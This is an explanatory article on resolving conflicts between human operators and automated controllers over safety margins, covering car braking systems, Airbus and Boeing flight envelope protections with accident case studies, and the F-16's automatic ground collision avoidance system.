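# Resolving conflicts between human operators and automated controllers over safety margins

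## What a safety margin is and how people and controllers come to disagree about it

A safety margin is the distance, time, speed or force between a machine's present state and the point where harm becomes unavoidable or the machine breaks a limit. An airliner flies with a margin above the speed at which its wings stop holding it up, and a car follows the next car with a margin of empty road. People long kept these margins themselves, by eye and by habit. Many machines now also have a controller, an automatic system that can move the controls itself. It works to a margin that its engineers chose beforehand, which may differ from the one the human operator keeps.

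At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway, a driver who likes a 1-second gap sits 30 m behind the next car. A cruise controller set to 1.8 seconds keeps 54 m. When the gap is between those distances, the driver presses the accelerator and the controller applies the brakes, but the car cannot do both. This is an authority conflict, in which the human and the controller command incompatible actions on the same resource, here the car's speed.

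Authority is the power to determine what the machine does, but the word is used in two senses. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US study of air traffic control, reserves "automation authority" for functions that the human cannot override. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) uses "authority" for the amount of control effort that the driver and the automation each supply. Both senses matter because a controller can have authority that the driver cannot override, but only over a small part of the brake's travel. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, the French aerospace researchers Tessier and Dehais (2012) also distinguish three levels of authority. A party may have access to a resource, be able to take it from the other party, or hold it with a guarantee that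 the other cannot take it back. If each can take it from the other, control can pass back and forth indefinitely, which they call inefficient or even dangerous.

An override occurs when one party's command replaces or cancels the other's. A driver may override the cruise controller by pressing the accelerator, and an emergency brake may override the driver's accelerator. A controller can also act without cancelling anything. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a system that brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

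### Five sources of disagreement

*A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* sorts conflicts by whether they arise in intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making or action. For conflicts over a safety margin, it helps to treat reaction time and the consequences of a wrong decision as separate sources. The person and the controller may then differ in their information, predictions, goals or reaction times, or in the weight they give to avoiding needless action and late action.

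The simplest source of disagreement is that the person and the machine have different information. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) point out in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, a set of rules for designers, that some data reach both parties, some only the person, some only the machine, and some neither. Radar measures closing speed better than the eye does, but the driver may have seen brake lights three cars further on. In their example, an automated car may register obstacles on a clear road if mud covers a sensor. They warn that automation cannot reliably detect this sort of mismatch between its own readings and the world.

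A driver and an automated controller with the same information can still predict different outcomes. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, ran a simplified emergency-braking program over drone recordings of real traffic. The program projects each road user's current motion up to five seconds ahead and checks whether the car's path meets anyone else's. If a predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds and is less than 1.6 seconds away, the program calls for partial braking; below 0.6 seconds, it calls for full braking. It never called for braking in 35,961 km of motorway driving, but did so at least 169 times in 602 km at intersections. Betschinske and Peters attribute the motorway result to the even flow of traffic there. At an intersection, people turn, yield and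 pull away, so a driver who expects the car ahead to finish its turn has no reason to brake, even when the program would predict a crash from that car's current motion.

Goals can clash even where the forecasts agree. The usual clash over a margin is between getting somewhere and staying clear of something. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, simulated a moving point that two controllers steer together, one of them standing in for the human, with equal shares of the command and with targets slightly apart. The result was a standoff, in which each side went on pushing towards its own target and the pushes never died away. It ended when Varga and colleagues let the automation's target drift towards the human's. (Their automation knew the human's target exactly, a luxury that real drivers seldom provide.)

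Reaction time does not explain why the controller keeps a larger gap than the driver. Suppose both cars brake equally hard from 30 m/s. The follower continues at full speed until its brakes engage, so each second of delay shortens the gap by 30 m. A driver who takes one second to react uses up all of a 1-second gap, while a controller that takes, say, 0.3 seconds uses 9 m. The controller could therefore follow closer than the person, yet its setting is 54 m. The extra room must serve some other purpose, such as allowing gentler braking, compensating for weaker brakes than those of the car ahead, or giving the driver time to take over. A driver who does not know the purpose will just find the controller too cautious.

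Then there is cost. Let *p* be the probability of harm if nobody acts, *L* the cost of acting too late and *C* the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as saying that *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a designer counts a crash as 1,000 times worse than a needless jolt, the controller should brake at a probability of about 0.1%. A driver who puts the ratio at 50 will wait for about 2%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and better sensors would not bring them together. (Formulas of the same family can also choose which party should prevail.)

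In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) observe that engineers tend to be cautious, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. They also think it almost impossible for one threshold to satisfy drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk. The effects of a needless stop also depend on the vehicle. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) studied city buses, where needless emergency braking can be harsh and make people less willing to accept the system.

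### Whose margin is wider, and who is right

It is tempting to assume that the controller always keeps the wider margin, and that the wider margin is the correct one. Either assumption can fail without the other, which leaves four combinations:

| | The human is right | The controller is right |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the wider margin | Mud on a sensor triggers the brakes on a road that the driver can see is empty. | A driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind, and the controller resists the turn. |
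| The human keeps the wider margin | A driver slows for children near the kerb, while a cruise controller that detects only vehicles holds its speed. | A driver brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge, which the controller has correctly ignored, with a lorry close behind. |

The columns matter for design because the value of a conflict depends on who is right. According to *A hierarchical framework*, a conflict is a nuisance and degrades performance if the human is right, but is desirable if the machine is right, because it warns the operator or overrules a mistake. A designer who simply minimises conflict will therefore remove some useful conflicts.

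Betschinske and Peters find three meanings of a "required" intervention in the literature on emergency braking. It can mean that the user would have expected the intervention, that some objective measure of danger had passed a threshold (though no measure is generally accepted), or that a collision would otherwise have happened. The same braking can meet one of these definitions and fail another, which makes it hard to say whether the controller was right to brake.

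The third meaning is the most appealing, but it depends on what would have happened without braking, which nobody can observe once the car has braked. Betschinske and Peters reconstruct this by keeping the other road user on the recorded path, moving the car along its own recorded path with the acceleration it had when the program predicted the collision, and checking whether the two collide. This assumes an inattentive driver, which is reasonable for a system meant mainly to rescue such drivers. A driver who had seen the hazard and meant to brake half a second later would still call the intervention needless, with some justification.

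### Nuisance and erroneous activations

A nuisance activation is an unnecessary intervention by a system that is working as designed, while an erroneous activation results from wrong data or a fault, as with the muddy sensor. Alarms can be a nuisance in the same way. In a hospital example from Jalaeian and colleagues, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold, so the monitor sounds constantly even though it measures the pulse correctly. Car engineers often call both kinds of activation "false positives", which makes published rates hard to interpret.

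Nuisance activations and broken sensors need different remedies. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), requires designers of cockpit alerts to prevent unnecessary ones and, separately, to let the crew suppress the attention-getting part of an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function. A better threshold helps with nuisance activations but does little about a broken sensor, for which the operator needs a second source of data or a way to silence the alert.

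Widening the automatic margin produces more nuisance activations for a fairly mechanical reason. A controller that acts earlier acts on more situations, and the added ones are those in which somebody still had time to sort things out. In the simulation by Betschinske and Peters, 210 of the 250 braking events that they kept for evaluation were partial braking, with its threshold of 1.6 seconds, and 40 were full braking, with its threshold of 0.6 seconds. (These are counts of all activations, needed and needless together.)

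When danger is rare, even an accurate controller can intervene needlessly more often than not. If one close approach in 1,000 is dangerous, a controller that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and misjudges 1% of the safe ones will make about ten needless interventions for every necessary one.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait longer before acting. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer that judges the situation at the latest possible moment has more information and makes fewer false interventions. That suits a system that brakes by itself, but a late warning gives the driver less time to respond. Leaving the false alarms in place is also risky. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) cautions that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and reduce its confidence, so the crew may ignore a real alert. Widening a margin to improve safety can therefore reduce safety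 if it causes frequent false alarms.

### Ways of settling a conflict

Designers and regulators have a handful of devices for deciding whose command takes effect:

- A hard limit stops the operator from going further for as long as the protecting system works normally.
- A soft limit gives way to deliberate extra effort, such as a stronger turn of a steering wheel that the controller has stiffened.
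- A disconnect switch lets the operator take the controller out of action during the conflict.
- A time-limited veto allows the operator a short period in which to refuse before the controller acts.
- Blending sends the machine a weighted average of the two commands.
- A rule that binds the human leaves the controls free but prescribes whose command to follow, as a red signal obliges a train driver to stop even where the line looks clear.
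- Disabling one party in advance removes the conflict before it starts, as when a crew sets a "battle short" that lets a military engine exceed its thermal limits in combat.

Real systems may combine a hard limit with an awkward way to disconnect it. According to the National Research Council, pilots of the Airbus A320 could get past its hard flight limits only by turning off certain flight control computers, while the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 had soft limits.

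A system that lets the human veto the controller's actions needs a default for when the human doesn't respond. In the ten-level scale of automation that the Council reproduces from Sheridan, the computer goes ahead if the human does not object in time. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), on unmanned aircraft, cites the opposite default, in which the vehicle makes an emergency stop if the remote operator never answers. Blending the human's and the controller's commands can cause a collision. If the human steers left around an obstacle and the controller steers right with equal weight, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into it.

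### The dispute over the last word

*Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety engineering podcast DisasterCast, calls the general dispute the "Question of Final Authority". The dispute is over whether automation should prevent every state that its designers judge dangerous, or whether the operator should be able to use any control at any time. It also comes up in medicine, where a drug pump may have dose limits that a doctor can override or limits that nobody can override.

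Jalaeian and colleagues argue that operators must always be able to take full control because people remain responsible for what the system does. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation pushed the nose down against its pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. Another reason, from the National Research Council, is that no designer can foresee everything a complex environment will produce. These are serious arguments, but Jalaeian and colleagues based their rule on a literature review and comments from 21 practitioners, and they say their heuristics still need empirical testing.

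Inagaki and Sheridan reply that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's inaction, and the driver heeds the warning. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to heed a warning, so it can never do worse at preventing the accident. By the same reasoning, a hard limit never does worse than a soft one. Both conclusions follow almost directly from how the systems are defined. But when the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, a hard limit blocks a safe lane change, while a soft limit lets the driver override it.

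Drivers seem to feel that difference. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a hard block on a lane change they wanted to make. The simulated computer never made an error, so bad interventions do not explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine take authority automatically while leaving the human a way to take it back.

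Other designers try to use mathematical constraints to keep a machine from reaching dangerous states. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) confines the machine's actual path to a safety envelope. If the software computes such an envelope from a path that the automation has already altered, unsafe assistance shifts the envelope too. The paper therefore proposes computing the envelope from a baseline that does not depend on the assistance.

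## Flight envelope limits on Airbus and Boeing airliners

Airliners have flown inside a computed safety envelope since 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service. The A320 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Because every command passes through software, Airbus could block any command that would take the aircraft past a set limit. Boeing could have done the same with the 777 in 1995, but it made such commands harder to give without blocking them. The two makers' aircraft therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of hard and soft limits on the same margins.

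### Stall, angle of attack and load factor

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, so an aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level can have a large angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and lift drops, which is called a stall. The pilot must lower the nose to recover, but a frightened pilot near the ground will be reluctant to do so.

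Load factor, written *n*, is lift divided by weight. In steady level flight *n* is 1, or "1 g". At 2.5 g the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight, and everybody on board feels that much heavier. US and European rules require the structure of a large airliner to withstand a limit load of at least 2.5 g without permanent damage, and one and a half times that load without breaking.

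Bank and load are linked because lift tilts with the wings. At a bank angle φ, only the part *L* cos φ of the lift *L* still holds the aircraft up. To stay level, that part must equal the weight *W*, so

*L* cos φ = *W*, and therefore *n* = *L*/*W* = 1/cos φ.

In a level turn, a 30-degree bank needs about 1.15 g, a 60-degree bank needs 2 g, and a 67-degree bank needs about 2.6 g. Stalling speed rises with the square root of this load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots with its wings level would stall at about 192 knots in the 67-degree turn.

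### What the controls do as the pilot pulls back

Airbus flight computers normally apply a set of rules called "normal law". On the A320 and A330, it keeps the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g, or between 0 and 2 g with the slats and flaps extended. It limits bank to 67 degrees, and if the pilot releases the stick beyond 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33. At 67 degrees and 2.5 g, the vertical part of the lift equals 98% of the weight, so the steepest bank the software allows is also about the steepest level turn the structure is certified for.

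The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US accident investigators' report on US Airways flight 1549, sets out how the A320 limits angle of attack. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there, events run roughly as follows:

1. At ordinary speeds the stick commands load factor. The nose comes up at no more than 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls.
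2. The aircraft slows and its angle of attack grows. On the airspeed display, the speed falls into an amber strip, which starts at the lowest speed with a normal margin above the stall, and then into a black and amber one.
3. When the angle passes a threshold, which Airbus calls alpha-prot, the stick begins to command angle of attack instead of load factor. A centred stick now means alpha-prot. A stick at its back stop means alpha-max, a larger angle that is still short of the stall.
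4. If the speed goes on falling, the automatic throttle normally applies full thrust, wherever the pilot has left the thrust levers.
5. The aircraft settles at alpha-max. It climbs if it has the energy to do so and sinks if it does not, but it does not stall. When the pilot releases the stick, the angle returns to alpha-prot.

A Boeing 777 instead resists the same pull, using motors that push back on its conventional control column. The computers will not trim the aircraft to fly hands-off below a minimum manoeuvring speed, so a pilot who wants to go slower has to keep pulling. Near the stall, the force grows and the column shakes, but a pilot who keeps pulling will stall the aircraft. In a turn, the wheel resists once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank by force. The 787 follows the same principle.

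| | Airbus A320 and A330, normal law | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Stops at 2.5 g (2 g with slats out) | No fixed stop; the column gets heavier |
| Bank | Stops at 67° | Wheel resists beyond about 35° |
| Angle of attack | Stops at alpha-max, below the stall | Column gets heavier and shakes; a stall remains possible |
| Way past the limit | Switch off computers or data sources | Pull or turn harder |

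The 777 also has a guarded switch that disconnects its primary flight computers. The A320 has no single switch that does this, which became important in an incident near Bilbao in 2014.

### The case for each kind of limit

Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots use more of an aircraft's performance, because pilots don't have to add their own safety margin to the official one. Suppose a ground warning startles a pilot who is flying in cloud toward a hillside. In an older aircraft, a pilot who pulls too gently may hit the hill, and one who pulls too hard may stall or overload the wings. Few airline pilots have ever flown at 2.5 g, so they would not recognise it by feel, and most would pull less hard than they safely could. On an Airbus, the pilot can pull to the stop at once, and the computers keep the aircraft within its limits.

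Pilots sometimes overload aircraft for no good reason. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an older Airbus A300 without fly-by-wire, flew into another aircraft's wake. The first officer swung the rudder from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The A320's limits on pitch, bank and load would not have prevented the breakup, because the force came from rudder reversals, but a limit on those reversals would have.

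The argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to exceed the certified 2.5 g in an emergency. An airliner must survive 2.5 g undamaged and 3.75 g without breaking, which leaves a reserve between the two. Using that reserve may bend the aircraft, but that is better than hitting the ground. A hard limit at 2.5 g prevents the pilot from making this choice, even though only the pilot can see when it is necessary.

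Advocates of this view often cite China Airlines flight 006. On 19 February 1985 one engine of the Boeing 747SP lost power at 41,000 feet, north-west of San Francisco. The crew did not correct the resulting sideways pull with the rudder. The autopilot held the wings level for as long as it could, and when the captain disconnected it the aircraft rolled over and fell into a steep dive. Loads of roughly 5 g tore pieces off the tail before the pilots levelled out at around 10,000 feet, but everybody survived.

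A rough calculation suggests that the crew did not need 5 g, though it leaves room for doubt. An aircraft that pulls out of a vertical dive at a constant speed *v* and a constant load factor *n* loses a height of (*v*²/*g*) × ln[*n*/(*n* − 1)], where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second, it loses about 4,700 feet at 5 g and 10,700 feet at 2.5 g. The difference is about 6,000 feet, and the crew had about 10,000 feet left. The difference would have used up all of that height only near the speed of sound. Most of these assumptions overstate the extra height lost under a hard limit of 2.5 g, because the real dive was not vertical throughout and the peak loads were brief. However, a real aircraft gains speed during a longer pull-out, so a 2.5 g recovery would lose more height than the formula suggests.

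The example shows that an airliner can survive twice its certified load, but it is weak evidence that pilots need to be able to reach that load. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have fallen, because its computers would have held the wings level despite the dead engine, which seems right as long as normal law kept working. Boeing's later 777 would probably have prevented the dive too, because it automatically applies rudder when one engine loses thrust. The 747SP had no computed limit of either kind. Its crew spent most of the dive disoriented in cloud, and they seem unlikely to have chosen deliberately to use the structural reserve when they reached 5 g.

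### US Airways 1549

US Airways flight 1549 was an unusual test of a hard limit that worked correctly. On 15 January 2009 the A320 flew into a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River. In the last seconds he wanted to raise the nose to soften the impact, as any pilot would just before touchdown.

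The aircraft flew at or slightly below the lowest normal speed for most of the descent, and its angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down. The captain pulled back progressively on the stick below 100 feet, pulled harder below 50 feet, and held it against its back stop for the final two seconds. The aircraft touched the water at 125 knots, descending at 12.5 feet per second, with an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees. Alpha-max for that weight and flap setting was 17.5 degrees. The NTSB concluded from an Airbus simulation that the computers had weakened the captain's nose-up commands even though about 3.5 degrees of margin remained.

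Holding the stick fully back does not always bring the aircraft to alpha-max, the maximum angle of attack. The flight manual stated that the angle would not exceed this maximum, but also that extra features could keep the aircraft from reaching it. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes a technical study that identifies the feature in the Hudson landing as a "phugoid damping" term. A phugoid is a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back, and damping it means resisting changes in the flight path. This helps at altitude but can oppose a landing flare, which is a deliberate change of flight path. The post is a second-hand source, though its touchdown figures agree with the official ones.

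How much harm the feature did is debatable. The summary in the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* goes as far as to say that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB was milder. It found that the aircraft gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that time, and that the limits let the captain pull fully back without any risk of a stall. (It is not obvious how the first of these findings squares with 3.5 unused degrees.)

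Simulator trials suggest that low speed was the bigger problem. The certification case for landing on water assumed a flight path half a degree below level at touchdown, but flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees. When pilots tried for the half-degree path in an engineering simulator, 11 of 12 usable runs ended between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed drop. At a higher speed, the captain could have slowed the descent more, and the protection would have intervened later.

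The pilot had few cues that he was flying too slowly. The A320's stick does not get heavier near the limit, and the airspeed display is easy to miss in an emergency. The aircraft has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded in the last 300 feet. A soft limit has an advantage here regardless of who has final authority, because a column that pushes back lets the pilot feel how much margin is left even while looking at the river.

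The computers on flight 1549 kept the limit in force until the aircraft reached the water. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The NTSB recommended that airlines teach pilots about this protection, because Airbus's training material did not mention that it could weaken their commands. The NTSB did not ask Airbus to remove it.

### When the angle-of-attack data are wrong

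On the Hudson the computers had accurate data. With false data a hard limit can do something worse than withhold a few degrees of pitch, because it may push the nose down against a pilot who has no reason to descend. (The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS also acted on false angle-of-attack readings, though it was a different kind of system.)

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply the aircraft's computers with air data began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand amid repeated, contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

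The captain immediately pulled back on the stick to hold his altitude, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and he climbed back after losing 690 feet. The pitch-down had thrown people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

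The computers had a safeguard against this kind of fault. They compared three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but failed when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, and the false reading then entered the calculation. Airbus had not found this flaw in its reviews or tests in the early 1990s.

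The captain regained control only because the false command ended. It lasted less than two seconds, and pulling harder would not have shortened it. He flew manually to Learmonth using the standby instruments and landed there. Airbus then redesigned the check. The ATSB counted this as the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and judged that it fell within the probability that certification rules accept for a "hazardous" failure. Measured by frequency, this hard limit did very well, which matters when the main evidence against it is a single vivid accident.

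The problem on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on 5 November 2014 developed more slowly. According to the German investigators' interim report (BFU, 2015), two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place about eight minutes after take-off, at readings of about 4.5 degrees. This caused no trouble at first because 4.5 degrees was an acceptable angle. But the alpha-prot threshold falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and as the A321 kept climbing and accelerating, the threshold fell to the frozen reading.

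The commander noticed the warning band on the speed display rising unusually fast. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose to gain speed. By then alpha-prot was 4.2 degrees, so the protection activated at once and lowered the nose further. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back to stop the descent, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

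The numbers explain why he then had to keep pulling. With a centred stick, the computers aim for alpha-prot. They measured 4.5 degrees, wanted 4.2 and lowered the nose, but a frozen sensor never registers the change, so they went on lowering it. To cancel the push, the pilot has to command the false 4.5 degrees. At the moment of disconnection alpha-max was 5.8 degrees, so if the stick's scale is proportional, that took about a fifth of its travel:

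(4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19.

As the aircraft gained speed, both thresholds fell further, and the required pull on the stick grew to about two-thirds of its full travel. If alpha-max itself had dropped below the frozen reading, no stick position would have stopped the nose-down motion. Airbus later warned operators that this could happen.

The third sensor was working, but the computers rejected it because its reading differed from the other two. Voting among sensors protects against a single failure, but it puts the crew at a disadvantage when two sensors fail in the same way, which can easily happen when the cause is the weather.

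The crew found no procedure in the handbook for their situation, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians on the ground. On the technicians' suggestion they switched off the third data unit, which was working correctly, and saw no change. The technicians then looked at the transmitted sensor values and realised that the first two sensors had probably frozen. At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the trouble began, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers no longer had two accepted sources, so they switched out of normal law and disabled the protection, which allowed the commander to let go of the stick.

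In principle, crews could overrule the computers in both kinds of event. On Qantas 72 the false command was over before anyone could have done so. Near Bilbao the crew had time, but needed outside experts to find the right switch. Within five weeks Airbus had sent operators a procedure to turn off two of the three data units, and the European regulator EASA had made it mandatory. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required US operators of the A330 and A340 to add an emergency procedure for the same fault to their flight manuals. Because of these steps, the BFU issued no recommendations of its own. Crews now have a checklist for a problem that had taken 55 minutes to solve, but they must still recognise the fault before they can use it.

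False data can also arise inside the flight computers. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its crew. They diverted to Tampa with injured passengers. Airbus announced in late November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA ordered airlines to replace or reload one version of the A320 family's elevator and aileron computer before further flight, which affected roughly 6,000 aircraft. These computers also enforce the envelope limits, so comparing sensors more carefully would not remove this risk. The ATSB had considered a particle strike as a possible trigger on Qantas 72 but lacked the evidence to decide. It described such strikes as a continuing risk for airborne equipment.

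### When the protections drop out

Hard limits need trustworthy data, so Airbus designed its aircraft to remove them when the data become doubtful. The level below normal law is "alternate law", in which the computers keep only some protections. The aircraft loses its stall protection if two air-data sources fail or the remaining ones disagree. The next level down is "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the stick and no protections remain. Boeing's 777 has similar levels and also loses its envelope protection, but its pilots have always had to fly as though a stall were possible.

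The change to alternate law rescued the crew near Bilbao, but five years earlier it had exposed another crew to a stall. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law. One of the pilots commanded the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, which normal law would have prevented. The crew did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

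After the step down, the crew must notice that the control law has changed, stop relying on a limit they have had for their whole career on the type, and fly accurately on instruments that may be the source of the problem. On Qantas 72, the display showed that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost, but this message appeared among so many scrolling fault messages that the crew could not work through them. They noticed that the automatic trim had stopped and took this to mean that they were in direct law.

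Sometimes a protection fails without the crew knowing. An angle-of-attack sensor stuck at a low reading will not trigger any protection as the real angle rises towards the stall. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the loss of an A320 near Perpignan, France, whose crew were checking its low-speed behaviour at a relatively low altitude before an airline returned it from lease. Workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three and froze in flight. The crew slowed the aircraft without knowing the sensors were blocked, and lost control.

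## Automatic ground collision avoidance and automatic landing

A pilot lost in cloud can fly an A320 into a mountain without exceeding the aircraft's limits on speed, bank or load. Investigators call it controlled flight into terrain when an airworthy aircraft under its pilot's control hits the ground, water or an obstacle by mistake. Fighter pilots are especially at risk because they fly low, turn hard enough to black out, and are often focused on a target. The US Air Force had 34 such accidents with its F-16 fighters between 1992 and 2004, in which 24 people died (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*).

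The Air Force responded with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a controller that takes over the F-16 just before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Its safety margin is narrower than the one a sensible pilot keeps, so the two rarely conflict in ordinary flying. They do conflict when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and occasionally when an alert pilot intends to fly that low.

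### How the F-16 recovers itself

The recovery runs in five steps:

1. A computer uses the aircraft's position, altitude and motion to predict its path over the next few seconds.
2. It compares that path with a terrain profile, which it draws from a digital map of ground elevations stored on board.
3. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to turn away.
4. If the pilot does not act, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
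5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the controller hands control back to the pilot.

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how automatic ground collision avoidance saved a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called "recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds to impact, the aircraft rolled upright, pulled 5 g and levelled off. The instructor could not tell whether the student had woken up or the controller had acted until they watched the recording after the flight.

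The hard pull is what allows the controller to wait so long. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive of angle γ, at a constant speed *v* and load factor *n*, loses a height of

(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)].

An aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 750 m of altitude if it pulls out at 5 g and 2,580 m at 2 g. A controller limited to 2 g would therefore have to take over more than 1,800 m higher, and it would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to pull out of anyway.

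### Three requirements, in order

Amy Burns, a program manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gave Shapiro the system's three requirements in order of priority:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either of them in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation.
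- **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

There are two reasons to rank avoiding a nuisance above avoiding a fatal crash. Pulling a fighter up in the middle of an attack makes it much less useful in combat, and pilots switch off equipment that annoys them. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA on bringing the system to light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note that private pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that sound too often.

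Suppose one controller prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but pilots turn it off for half of their flying time. If the danger is spread evenly over that time, the controller prevents only 49% of collisions. A second controller that waits longer before acting and prevents 90%, but that pilots always leave on, prevents nearly twice as many. The ranking is therefore partly a way to prevent more crashes.

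The requirements cannot be strictly ranked, though, because a controller that never acted would satisfy the first two perfectly without preventing any collisions. In practice the first two work as constraints, and the designers get as much protection as they can within them. Better predictions also ease the trade-off. According to Fabara, engineers adjusted the predicted paths, the recoveries and the altitude buffers after 2010, which both widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations.

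"Do no harm" depends heavily on accurate terrain data. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, report that inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data caused nearly all of its serious early deficiencies. Such data can trigger a violent pull-up over flat ground (an erroneous activation) or keep the system from detecting a real hill.

### What 0.3 seconds of override costs

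Fighter pilots once resisted automatic ground collision avoidance, according to Mark Skoog, a NASA project manager who had worked on it. AOPA, a US association of private pilots, cited him in *automation saves another pilot*. Pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, so the team that tested an early version on a modified F-16 let them override it at any time.

Flight tests and discussions with test pilots of the F-22, another fighter, changed the team's mind. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes Skoog's account. Even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum height set for the test. In hard pull-ups, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height from an override of 0.3 seconds.

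The delay alone explains a good part of this. In the 60-degree dive at 250 m/s, the aircraft loses height at 250 × sin 60° ≈ 217 m/s. In 0.3 seconds it falls

217 × 0.3 ≈ 65 m,

or about 210 feet. An override in the wrong direction costs more, because the pilot also steepens the dive or tilts the lift sideways, and the autopilot must undo that before it can continue the recovery. The controller has only its altitude buffer to absorb the loss, since it waited until the last moment to act.

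The team then set different rules for different stick movements. The pilot could no longer affect roll or yaw during a recovery, but he could still pull harder than the autopilot, up to the limit on angle of attack. He could stop the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

This arrangement makes sense because the pilot is likely to be disoriented. A disoriented pilot has a false sense of which way is up, so small corrections in roll are likely to be wrong, but a harder pull shortens the recovery once the wings are level. The pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre deliberately, but cannot partly counteract it. In a last-second recovery that would be the worst option, because the aircraft would follow neither the pilot's plan nor the controller's.

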